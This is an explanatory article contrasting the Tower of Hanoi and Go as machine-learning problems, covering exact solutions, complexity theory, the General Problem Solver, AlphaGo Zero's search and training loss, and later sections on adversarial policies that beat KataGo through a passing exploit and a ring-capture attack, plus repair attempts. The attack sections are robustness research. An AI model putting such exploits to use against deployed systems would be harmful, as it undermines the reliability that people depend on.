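# Tower of Hanoi and Go: why they differ in difficulty for machine learning, and what the difference says about the limits of AI

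## Tower of Hanoi, Go and the measures of difficulty

The Tower of Hanoi is a one-player puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Go is a two-player board game that people in East Asia have played for more than 2,500 years. The rules of each fit in a few sentences, and AI researchers have used both as test problems for decades. A person can solve the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake by following one short rule, although the solution may take thousands or millions of moves. Nobody knows such a rule for perfect play in Go, but computer programs have been beating the best human players since 2016.

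Those programs were built with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves from data or practice instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. The Tower of Hanoi doesn't need machine learning, since a programmer can write the full instructions in a few lines. But a learning system that has to find those instructions itself, or follow them for a very long time, faces a different problem from a programmer who already has them. Which of the two tasks is harder for a machine therefore depends on how one measures difficulty, and the usual measures give different results.

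### The puzzle and its exact solution

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. In the classic version, n discs of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, and the task is to bring them all to the third peg in as few moves as possible (Alekseyev and Berger, 2013, *Solving the Tower of Hanoi with Random Moves*). Each move transfers the top disc from one peg to another.

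The pegs are labelled A, B and C, and the discs are numbered from 1, the smallest. Moving three discs from A to C takes seven moves: disc 1 to C, disc 2 to B, disc 1 to B, disc 3 to C, disc 1 to A, disc 2 to C, disc 1 to C. The first three moves put the two smaller discs on B, the fourth puts the largest disc on C, and the last three put the two smaller discs on top of it.

This works for any number of discs. To move n discs from A to C, you move the top n − 1 discs to B, move disc n to C, then move the n − 1 discs from B to C. The procedure is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, but it ends because each repetition involves one disc fewer. The largest disc doesn't restrict how the smaller ones move, because any of them can sit on it.

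If T(n) is the number of moves the recursive method takes for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(0) = 0. Adding one to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 starts at 1 and doubles with each disc. Hence T(n) = 2^n − 1. No method uses fewer moves. Disc n, the largest, has to leave A at some point, and it can only do so when all the smaller discs are on a single other peg, which takes at least T(n − 1) moves. After the last move of disc n, the smaller discs are again together on one peg, and moving them to C takes at least T(n − 1) more. Ten discs therefore need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. In the legend that came with the puzzle, priests move 64 golden discs, which would take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

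Someone who follows the recursive method has to remember which half-finished subtasks are still open. There is an equivalent rule that needs almost no memory:

- On every odd-numbered move, shift disc 1 one peg along in a fixed cycle.
- On every even-numbered move, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disc 1.

The only remaining choice is the direction of the cycle. If n is odd, disc 1 goes A, C, B, A; if n is even, it goes A, B, C, A. In the wrong direction, every move is still legal, but after 2^n − 1 moves the tower stands on B instead of C. The first move therefore depends on the parity of n, a kind of fact that neural networks often struggle to learn from examples. This dependence comes from the recursion. For disc n to reach C, disc n − 1 must first go to B, which requires disc n − 2 to go to C first, and the required peg keeps alternating down to disc 1.

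The same alternation gives the right next move from any legal position, including one reached by mistake. The solver works from the largest disc down to disc 1, assigning each a target peg, starting with C for the largest. If a disc is already on its target, the next disc down gets the same target. If it is elsewhere, every smaller disc must move to the remaining peg before it can move to its target, so the remaining peg becomes the target for the next disc down. The solver then moves the smallest disc that is not on its target to that target.

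The same pass also gives the distance to the goal, since each misplaced disc k adds 2^(k − 1) moves. Suppose discs 3 and 1 are on A and disc 2 is on B. Disc 3 should be on C, which adds 4. Discs 2 and 1 should then both be on B, but disc 1 is not, which adds 1. The goal is therefore five moves away, and the next move is disc 1 to B. Romik (2008), in *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata*, gives the distance as a sum of this form and notes that no position is more than 2^n − 1 moves from the goal. The average distance from a random position is two-thirds of that maximum.

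Much of this tidiness belongs to the standard version of the puzzle, at least for people. In *The Tower of Hanoi*, Freiberger (2012) interviewed the mathematician Andreas Hinz, who has worked with psychologists on using the puzzle to test patients' ability to plan. Extra discs add little difficulty once a person has the method, but with arbitrary starting and finishing arrangements the puzzle becomes, in Hinz's words, "pretty hard". The largest disc out of place may then have to move twice instead of once, and it isn't easy to see which. A computer can work this out easily, and Romik built a simple machine that does so after checking the positions of fewer than two discs on average. A fourth peg makes the puzzle easier to play because there is more room, but the four-peg version lacks the neat structure behind the exact solution, and in 2012 nobody could prove how long its shortest solution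 was. Ciril Petr, one of Hinz's co-authors, wrote in 2019 that Thierry Bousch had settled the case of four pegs in 2014 and that five or more remained open.

### The rules of Go, and how many positions they allow

Go has few rules, which *Playing Games with Algorithms*, by Demaine and Hearn, summarises in a short paragraph. Black and White take turns either placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an opposing group and removes it from the board by filling the last empty point next to it (its last "liberty"). The ko rule stops players from endlessly capturing and recapturing the same stone. At the end, each player counts territory, the empty points that their stones surround, and adds either their stones on the board or the stones they captured, depending on the country.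 The higher score wins.

Each of the 361 intersections is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172. Most are illegal because they contain a group with no liberties. According to MathWorld, the computer scientist John Tromp completed the exact count of legal positions on 20 January 2016. There are about 2 × 10^170, a little over one per cent of the arrangements.

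Go has far more possible games than positions. In his 1994 thesis on computers and games, Victor Allis estimated that an expert game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. Raising 250 to the 150th power gives roughly 10^360 possible games.

### What a program can use to choose a move

Most of the systems applied to Tower of Hanoi and Go use neural networks, which are large mathematical functions containing many numbers that training adjusts step by step.

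Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to reward more likely. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that proposes a move in each position. A value estimate predicts how likely a position is to lead to a win or a solution. Tree search looks ahead through branching sequences of possible moves before making a move. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can write out moves when given a description of the position.

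For the Tower of Hanoi, the rule for the next move is a perfect policy and the distance sum is a perfect value estimate, so tree search is unnecessary. Nobody can write down a perfect policy or a perfect value estimate for Go. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, describes how the program AlphaGo instead used a trained policy network, a trained value network, and a tree search that drew on both.

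| Measure | Tower of Hanoi with n discs | Go on the 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| State space | 3^n positions: 27 for three discs, 59,049 for ten | About 2 × 10^170 legal positions |
| Branching factor | Three at most | Roughly 250 |
| Solution length | 2^n − 1 moves | No fixed solution; about 150 moves in an expert game |
| Cost of computing the right next move | One pass over the n discs | No cheap method known |
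| Feedback | None before the goal, unless a designer adds some | A result at the end of every game |
| Tolerance for mistakes | A slip costs at most two extra moves, but none is allowed if the solution must be the shortest | Small errors often survivable, because the opponent errs too |

The Tower of Hanoi has a small branching factor because disc 1 can always move to either of the other two pegs, and at most one move is legal between those two pegs. When all the discs are on one peg, only the two moves of disc 1 are legal.

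Irpan (2016) argues that the size of a game's state space is a poor measure of its difficulty, though it gets the most attention in popular accounts of Go, which usually compare it to the number of atoms in the universe. As a counterexample, Irpan describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or two rocks from a pile, and whoever cannot move loses. The pile can be any size, so the game has infinitely many states, but the winning strategy is trivial: always leaving the opponent a multiple of three. The states therefore reduce to three kinds, according to the remainder when the number of rocks is divided by three.

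The Tower of Hanoi is also a counterexample to the idea that difficulty simply tracks the number of states. A tower of 357 discs has more positions than Go, yet the rule given above for three discs still determines every move. Nobody could live long enough to finish the solution, but the next move would always be clear. Irpan argues in a blog post, without measuring it, that a game is harder for a program the less it can learn from one position about another. Chess players can judge a position surprisingly well by counting the pieces on each side. Go has no comparably simple count, and moving a single stone can change who is winning.

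The two tasks also differ in feedback, which the raw counts don't show. Both have a sparse reward, meaning that the only verdict built into the rules comes at the end. Two players who know only the rules of Go still finish their game, and normally one of them wins, but a beginner at the Tower of Hanoi may wander for a very long time without reaching the goal. Alekseyev and Berger calculated the exact average number of moves for a solver that picks uniformly among the legal moves, by treating the map of positions as a network of electrical resistors. The same calculation gives an average of about 142 moves for three discs, where the shortest solution takes seven, and about 14.6 million for ten discs, where the shortest takes 1,023. A program that starts by moving at random would need that many moves, on average, to get its first reward.

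The table entry on mistakes for the Tower of Hanoi covers two tasks that differ in difficulty, even though the puzzle is the same. In the first, a solver that notices a slip can take it back, because every legal move is reversible, adding only two moves in total. This makes the puzzle very forgiving, more so than Go, where a stone stays put unless the opponent captures it. In the second, the solver must write out the shortest solution from start to finish and a checker rejects the first deviation, so a single mistake means failure.

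### What complexity theory says, and about what

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Standard Go has a fixed 19×19 board, so theorists study a generalised version on an n×n board and ask which player wins from any given position if both play perfectly.

Demaine and Hearn survey the answers. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser showed in 1978 that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, like n² or n³. Their proof used no kos. J. M. Robson used kos to prove in 1983 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may double, or more than double, each time n increases by one. "Complete" means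 that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. Some problems in EXPTIME have been proved to have no polynomial-time solution, so generalised Go has none either. Robson's theorem is therefore stronger than most hardness results, which depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The Tower of Hanoi also takes exponential time, but only because the solution for n discs has at least 2^n − 1 moves to write out. The method is known in advance, and choosing each move takes only a pass over the discs. In Go, the exponential time is spent working out who is winning.

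These theorems do not rank games by how hard they are to learn. They concern what happens as the board grows, and any board of fixed size is a finite object. In principle a table could list the best move for every position, and looking up a move would take constant time, as Demaine and Hearn point out for checkers on the ordinary 8×8 board. Such a table for Go could never physically exist, because it would need about 10^170 entries, but the theorem does not rule it out. Checkers shows how loosely the theorems relate to difficulty on a real board. If nothing limits the number of moves between captures, checkers on growing boards is EXPTIME-complete, just like Go. Yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues have computed that perfect play from the opening position on the real board leads to a draw.

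The results are also about the worst case. A hardness proof builds positions that encode another hard problem, and two people playing to win would hardly ever reach them. A learning program needs good judgement about the positions that do come up, and it can win without playing perfectly as long as it plays better than its opponent.

Robson's theorem holds for the Japanese form of ko. Some other rule sets use "superko", which forbids the return of any earlier position, and the exact complexity of Go under those rules is an open problem. Lichtenstein and Sipser's lower bound still holds there, but Robson's argument does not work. Yet players who switch between rule sets notice little difference, and most games would end with the same result under either. This suggests that the theorem doesn't measure how hard Go is to learn, since it depends on a choice of rules that barely affects ordinary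 play.

Conversely, the Tower of Hanoi has a rule that takes little computation, but this does not show how a learner might find it. Complexity theory takes the best possible algorithm as given. A learning system has to find one from examples or rewards, and it may settle on an approximation that works for four discs and fails at eight.

### Subgoals that stay achieved

One measure of difficulty comes from research on planning, the part of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. The measure is whether the goal splits into pieces that a solver can finish one at a time, which comes closer to how a solver experiences a puzzle.

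*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) defines a set of subgoals as serializable if they can be achieved in some order without ever having to violate one that is already satisfied. No natural choice of subgoals for Rubik's Cube is serializable. For example, a solver who has finished one face has to break it up to fix the next.

The Tower of Hanoi passes the test if the subgoals are taken in the right order: "disc n is on C", then "disc n − 1 is on C", and so on down to disc 1. Once the largest disc is on C, it never has to move again, because any other disc can rest on it. The remaining problem is an ordinary Tower of Hanoi with one disc fewer.

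For three discs, the subgoals take four moves, then two, then one. With n discs, the first takes 2^(n − 1) moves, more than all the others combined. The subgoals are easy in the sense that the same method solves each one and nothing has to be undone, but they can be long. More generally, *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) shows that a problem with n serializable subgoals can require an exponentially long solution. This result counters an earlier hope in the field that planners could solve serialized subgoals extremely quickly because they would never have to backtrack.

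Korf's own program shows that solving subgoals in a poor order adds moves even on a puzzle as simple as the Tower of Hanoi. It solved puzzles with stored sequences of moves, called macros, which could disturb earlier subgoals as long as they restored them by the end. For the Tower of Hanoi it placed the discs in increasing order of size, which Korf notes is the opposite of the order in the classic solution. With three discs on A, his table of macros first moves disc 1 to C, which takes one move. It then takes three moves to get disc 2 to C with disc 1 back on top, and seven more to do the same for disc 3. The total is 11 moves instead of seven, because the program keeps building a small tower on C that it has to take away again. With more discs, the total approaches twice the minimum. The method still solves the puzzle, and it can also solve Rubik's Cube.

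*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) grades an order of subgoals by the "width" of the pieces it produces, which is roughly the number of facts about a position that a search has to track at once. An order counts as good if this width is small and bounded. Even the largest-disc-first order fails this test, because a problem of bounded width has a solution whose length grows only polynomially, and moving the largest disc to its target peg takes 2^(n − 1) moves. The paper also proves that an order whose pieces all have width zero is equivalent to a policy that solves the problem. Hanoi's rule for the next move is such a policy, because it divides the task into single moves.

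Korf had already noted that subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the goal" are serializable for any solvable puzzle, including Rubik's Cube, but are useful only if the solver can quickly tell whether a position really is one move closer. For the cube, Korf knew of no way to tell except exhaustive search. For the Tower of Hanoi, the distance sum provides a quick test. The best short explanation of why the puzzle is easy for anyone who understands it seems to be that it has useful subgoals at every scale, from the largest disc down to the next move, and that checking them takes very little computation.

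### The General Problem Solver

One of the first AI programs, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was built around subgoals of this sort. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on it in 1959. Its central technique was means–ends analysis, which A History of AI describes as a loop. The program finds a difference between the current situation and the desired one, and chooses a move that reduces it. If that move isn't possible yet, the program makes the missing preconditions into subgoals and treats them the same way, until it reaches a step it can take at once.

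With three discs, the loop starts from the most important difference, which is that disc 3 is on A and should be on C. Discs 1 and 2 block that move, so both have to be on B first. Moving disc 2 to B becomes a subgoal. Disc 1 blocks this move, and it can't go to B because disc 2 has to go there, so it must go to C. Nothing blocks disc 1, so the program moves it and then works back through its pending goals: disc 2 to B, disc 1 to B, disc 3 to C. It then starts again with disc 2 as the most important difference and completes the seven-move solution. The program never counts the discs or checks whether their number is odd, because the chain of preconditions determines the correct first move.

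The technique depends on knowing which difference is the most important. Korf (1982), in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, explains that GPS needs a set of differences and a complete ordering of them, and achieves the subgoals one at a time in that order. For the Tower of Hanoi the order is largest disc first. A person supplied this order to GPS, and with it most of what there is to know about the puzzle. The problems in the 1959 report, according to Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*, were mainly in logic, but the Tower of Hanoi suits the method almost perfectly and became a standard illustration of it. *A History of AI* lists it among the puzzles that GPS could solve, while GPS could not solve the general problems its name refers to.

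Other researchers tried to get programs to find the structure themselves. In *Designing an Artificial Student*, Hormann (1964) described Gaku, a system with separate mechanisms for planning and induction, and followed its behaviour on progressively harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Korf mentions that by 1982 a program by Michael Goldstein could construct the table of differences that GPS needed for the puzzle. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* reports an automated way to generate simplified versions of the problem, which cut the search space exponentially. The time saved depended on how much of the space a search would otherwise have explored, and was also exponential for breadth-first search, which explores all of it.

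None of this helped with Go. Means–ends analysis needs a list of differences between the present position and a won one, in an order that lets the program deal with each and then leave it alone. A Go player can't work that way, because a group of stones worth saving now may be worth giving up twenty moves later, and the opponent spends every other turn trying to undo the player's gains. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough measure of progress, and programs with enough computing power to search using such measures caught up with the best humans in 1997. Go programs took until 2016, 57 years after the GPS report, when AlphaGo, trained on human games and then on games against itself, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one.

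## Go: learning by self-play and search

DeepMind's programmers did not give AlphaGo rules for judging who is winning a game of Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked well enough, so programs had to learn them, first from databases of human games and later from self-play. AlphaGo started from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing itself, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

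The first AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million recorded positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played both sides. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to pick out plausible moves. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and with "rollouts", in which a fast, crude policy plays the game to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games or rollouts and merged the two networks into one. AlphaGo Zero is the simplest version, and later Go programs copied it.

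### One network with two outputs

The network is a function f whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. It takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The input consists of 17 grids of 19×19 points. Eight show the current player's stones now and on each of the previous seven turns, eight show the opponent's stones at the same times, and the last shows whose turn it is. The earlier positions matter because the current board alone doesn't always show whether the ko rule forbids a move.

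The first output, p, is the policy. It consists of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is the value estimate, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value of 0.2 means a 60 per cent chance of winning.

The network is convolutional, a design from image recognition. Each layer computes new numbers for every point on the board from the numbers at that point and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. A pattern the network learns in one corner therefore works in the other three. Information travels only a short distance in each layer, so the network needs many layers to relate one side of the board to the other.

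### One simulation of the search

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking at every possible sequence of four moves would mean examining almost four billion positions. AlphaGo Zero examined about 1,600 for each move during training. It chose them by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one position per simulation.

For each move a in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(a), the number of visits N(a), and the average value estimate Q(a) of the positions that the search has reached through that move. At every step down the tree it takes the move with the highest score:

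score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The constant c sets the balance between the two.

Take an invented position with three plausible moves, after 100 simulations, with c = 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
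|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 10 / 71 = 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 26 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10 / 27 = 0.11 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.2 × 10 / 5 = 0.40 | 0.30 |

C has the worst average but gets the next simulation, because four visits are not much evidence. The program plays C on its internal board, applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, and continues until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. Its move probabilities become the P values of the new branches, and its value estimate goes back up the path, changing sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

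Suppose the new position is worth +0.4 to the player choosing between A, B and C. The values from the four earlier visits to C added up to −0.4, so the total over five visits is now 0, and Q(C) rises to 0. C's score becomes 0.2 × √101 / 6, or 0.33, and C gets the next simulation too. If the new position had been worth −0.6 instead, Q(C) would have dropped to −0.2 and C's score to 0.13, and the next simulation would have gone to A.

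After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, it adds some randomness so that the games differ.

### How the search trains the network

Suppose that after 1,600 simulations A has 1,200 visits, B has 240 and C has 160. As shares of the total, these are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Silver and colleagues call these shares π, and report that they usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The training procedure therefore uses π as the target for p. For v it uses the result of the game, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

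loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

If v was 0.2, the first term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term measures the mismatch between p and π, and is 0.86 in the example; it would fall to 0.73 if p matched π exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training games. Training repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of 2,048 positions.

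The full loop has four parts, which run in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move.
2. The program stores each position with its visit shares π and the final result z.
3. Training updates a copy of the network on random positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

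A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better targets for the network. The first network has random weights, so its value estimates are meaningless, but the rules provide outside information by determining the winner of every finished game. Near the end of a game, the search also reaches finished positions directly. The network can presumably learn to judge those late positions first, which makes the search useful a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

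Three hours into its first training run, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it played with some grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. Surprisingly, it mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can zigzag across the whole board, only much later in training, although human beginners learn about them early. Whether a ladder works depends on stones far from where it starts, which is awkward for a network that combines information from neighbouring points.

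Like the exact distance sum for the Tower of Hanoi, the value estimate for Go measures how good a position is, but it is only approximate. The search makes up for some of its errors.

### Games, time, hardware and results

| Program | Training | Hardware in play | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion, October 2015 |
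| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play, over several months | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero's method, starting from human games | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million self-play games in 3 days | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million self-play games in 40 days | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
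| AlphaZero, 2018 version | Self-play for 13 days | 4 TPUs | 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. DeepMind (2017) credited the drop in the amount of hardware AlphaGo needed first to better chips and then to better algorithms. A course timeline from the University of Alberta also lists AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie of China in 2017.

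In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared learning from self-play with learning from human games by training an identical network on each. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, getting 60.4 per cent of them right on one collection, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The second comparison tested the larger version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search. With search, at five seconds per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the network always played the move it gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The network had learned a lot about Go, but the program needed search to be far better than people.

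AlphaZero dropped several Go-specific features of AlphaGo Zero, including its use of symmetry. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight for training. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours of training. In chess, it won 155 of 1,000 games against the champion program Stockfish and lost six. A separate instance learned each game, so no single trained network could play all three.

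An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives different figures for Go. It reports that AlphaZero trained for 34 hours on 21 million games, then beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. That run and the later 13-day run each used 5,000 TPUs just to generate games. Thirteen days on that many chips is about 178 years of work for one chip, so learning from the rules alone still took a lot of computation.

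In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street introduced KataGo, an open-source program that also learns by self-play and search but uses about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero which had trained for two weeks on thousands of GPUs.

### Why Go suits this method

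Every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself ended with a winner and a loser, even at the start of training, when its moves were random. White receives a few extra points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent ties, and AlphaGo Zero stopped and scored any game that reached 722 moves. Each result gave a training target for every position in the game. The reward is as sparse as in the Tower of Hanoi, but the wait for it is short and never exceeds 722 moves.

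In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so both sides win some games and the results help to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Against a fixed expert, a beginner loses whatever it plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in training a new network against a finished version of KataGo. The network had to start against older, weaker versions and move up as it began to win. Self-play raises the difficulty automatically. A puzzle has no opponent, so someone has to arrange for the learner to see easy instances first.

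The method also depends on similar positions having similar values. The three-day run trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or at most 1.4 billion different positions, fewer than one in 10^160 of those that are legal. Almost every position in a real game was new to the network, yet its estimates were good enough to win. Adding or removing one stone in a quiet area usually changes the prospects only a little, though a single stone can decide a game. The search also averages many of the network's estimates, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel out. Similarity and averaging help little when the value depends on an exact property like parity, which is why the same method fails on the simple game of Nim.

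Parts of a Go board carry information about the whole. Whether a group can survive depends largely on the stones around it, and the final score is a sum over points. KataGo's network therefore learns to predict which player will own each point at the end, as well as who will win. A player can lose the game and still own 150 points, so each game gives the network hundreds of training signals instead of only a win or loss. Wang and colleagues also found ownership prediction useful for their own learner, which at first lost nearly every game.

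Silver and colleagues list other ways in which the rules of Go match a convolutional network. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, and they define captures by adjacent points. The moves are also simple, since a player only places a stone or passes. Chess fits less well, because pawns move in one direction and a queen can cross the board in one turn. AlphaZero mastered chess anyway, which suggests that these features make learning easier but aren't necessary. By contrast, all three games it learned (Go, chess and shogi) had a clear result and an evenly matched opponent.

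AlphaGo Zero's network takes a 19×19 grid and returns 362 probabilities, so it cannot choose a move on a 25×25 board. KataGo trains on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 and also plays within that range. Success at Go therefore does not show length generalisation, which is the difficulty when a learner has seen towers of four discs and must solve one of eight.

Finally, a Go player can win without playing perfectly. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a player who is ahead can make some inefficient moves and still win. AlphaGo Lee lost all 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, so its play must have contained plenty of errors that a better player could punish, but those errors hardly mattered against Lee Sedol. Even a strong player can't recover from losing thirty stones at once, though, and the best Go programs turned out to make this mistake when an opponent set up the right position.

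### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that beats every human also plays well in the worst case. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available program and they expected it to be hard to exploit. Their adversary program could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its advantage was that during training it could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position. Its tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained only on its own moves because its goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

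The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, and KataGo's network scored the rest of the board as KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules that KataGo was using, territory with enemy stones still in it does not count. KataGo predicted that it would win these games by about 134 points on average, but it lost them by about 86.

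Either a lookahead of 32 simulations per move or a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early was enough to stop this attack. The researchers added the rule and trained a second adversary against the patched program, this time using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

The second attack depends on a large group in the shape of a ring. In Go, a group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill. A group that can't reach this state is dead, unless it escapes or captures some of the stones around it. The attack goes like this:

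1. The attacker places a small group in an area that KataGo controls. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere or makes moves that don't help.
3. The attacker closes the last way out, fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it.

Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. A person with a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved it. In games like this, KataGo's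 estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. A "visit" here is one simulation of the tree search:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

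The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

More search helped in individual positions. A Go expert on the team identified the last point in each of ten lost games at which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. Against an adversary trained against deeper search, however, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, even a billion visits produced a losing move.

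This fits how the search corrects errors, since averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If the network misjudges nearly every position that contains the ring, the average is also wrong, and the search gets no better information until it reaches the capture. On ordinary positions, KataGo needs very little search. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures tension on the board using KataGo's predictions of who will own each point, and in KataGo's self-play games the measurements were much the same at 20 visits as at 200.

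The adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this circle, because each player gets a single number and the player with the higher number is expected to win more often.

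People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on the same server, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks on several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The adversary did far worse than people against unfamiliar opponents, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even these rates are remarkable for a beginner, since the best humans almost never beat either program.

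### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. One of the retrained networks won all 50 of its games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

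Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence further and tried two others. They had reasons to expect success, because the programs were far stronger than people, an attacker could only make legal moves, and the weakness was so well defined that one could explain to a novice how to avoid it.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
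|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 KataGo) | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 KataGo) | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such practice (May 2024 KataGo) | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
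| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 4% | 4,096 |
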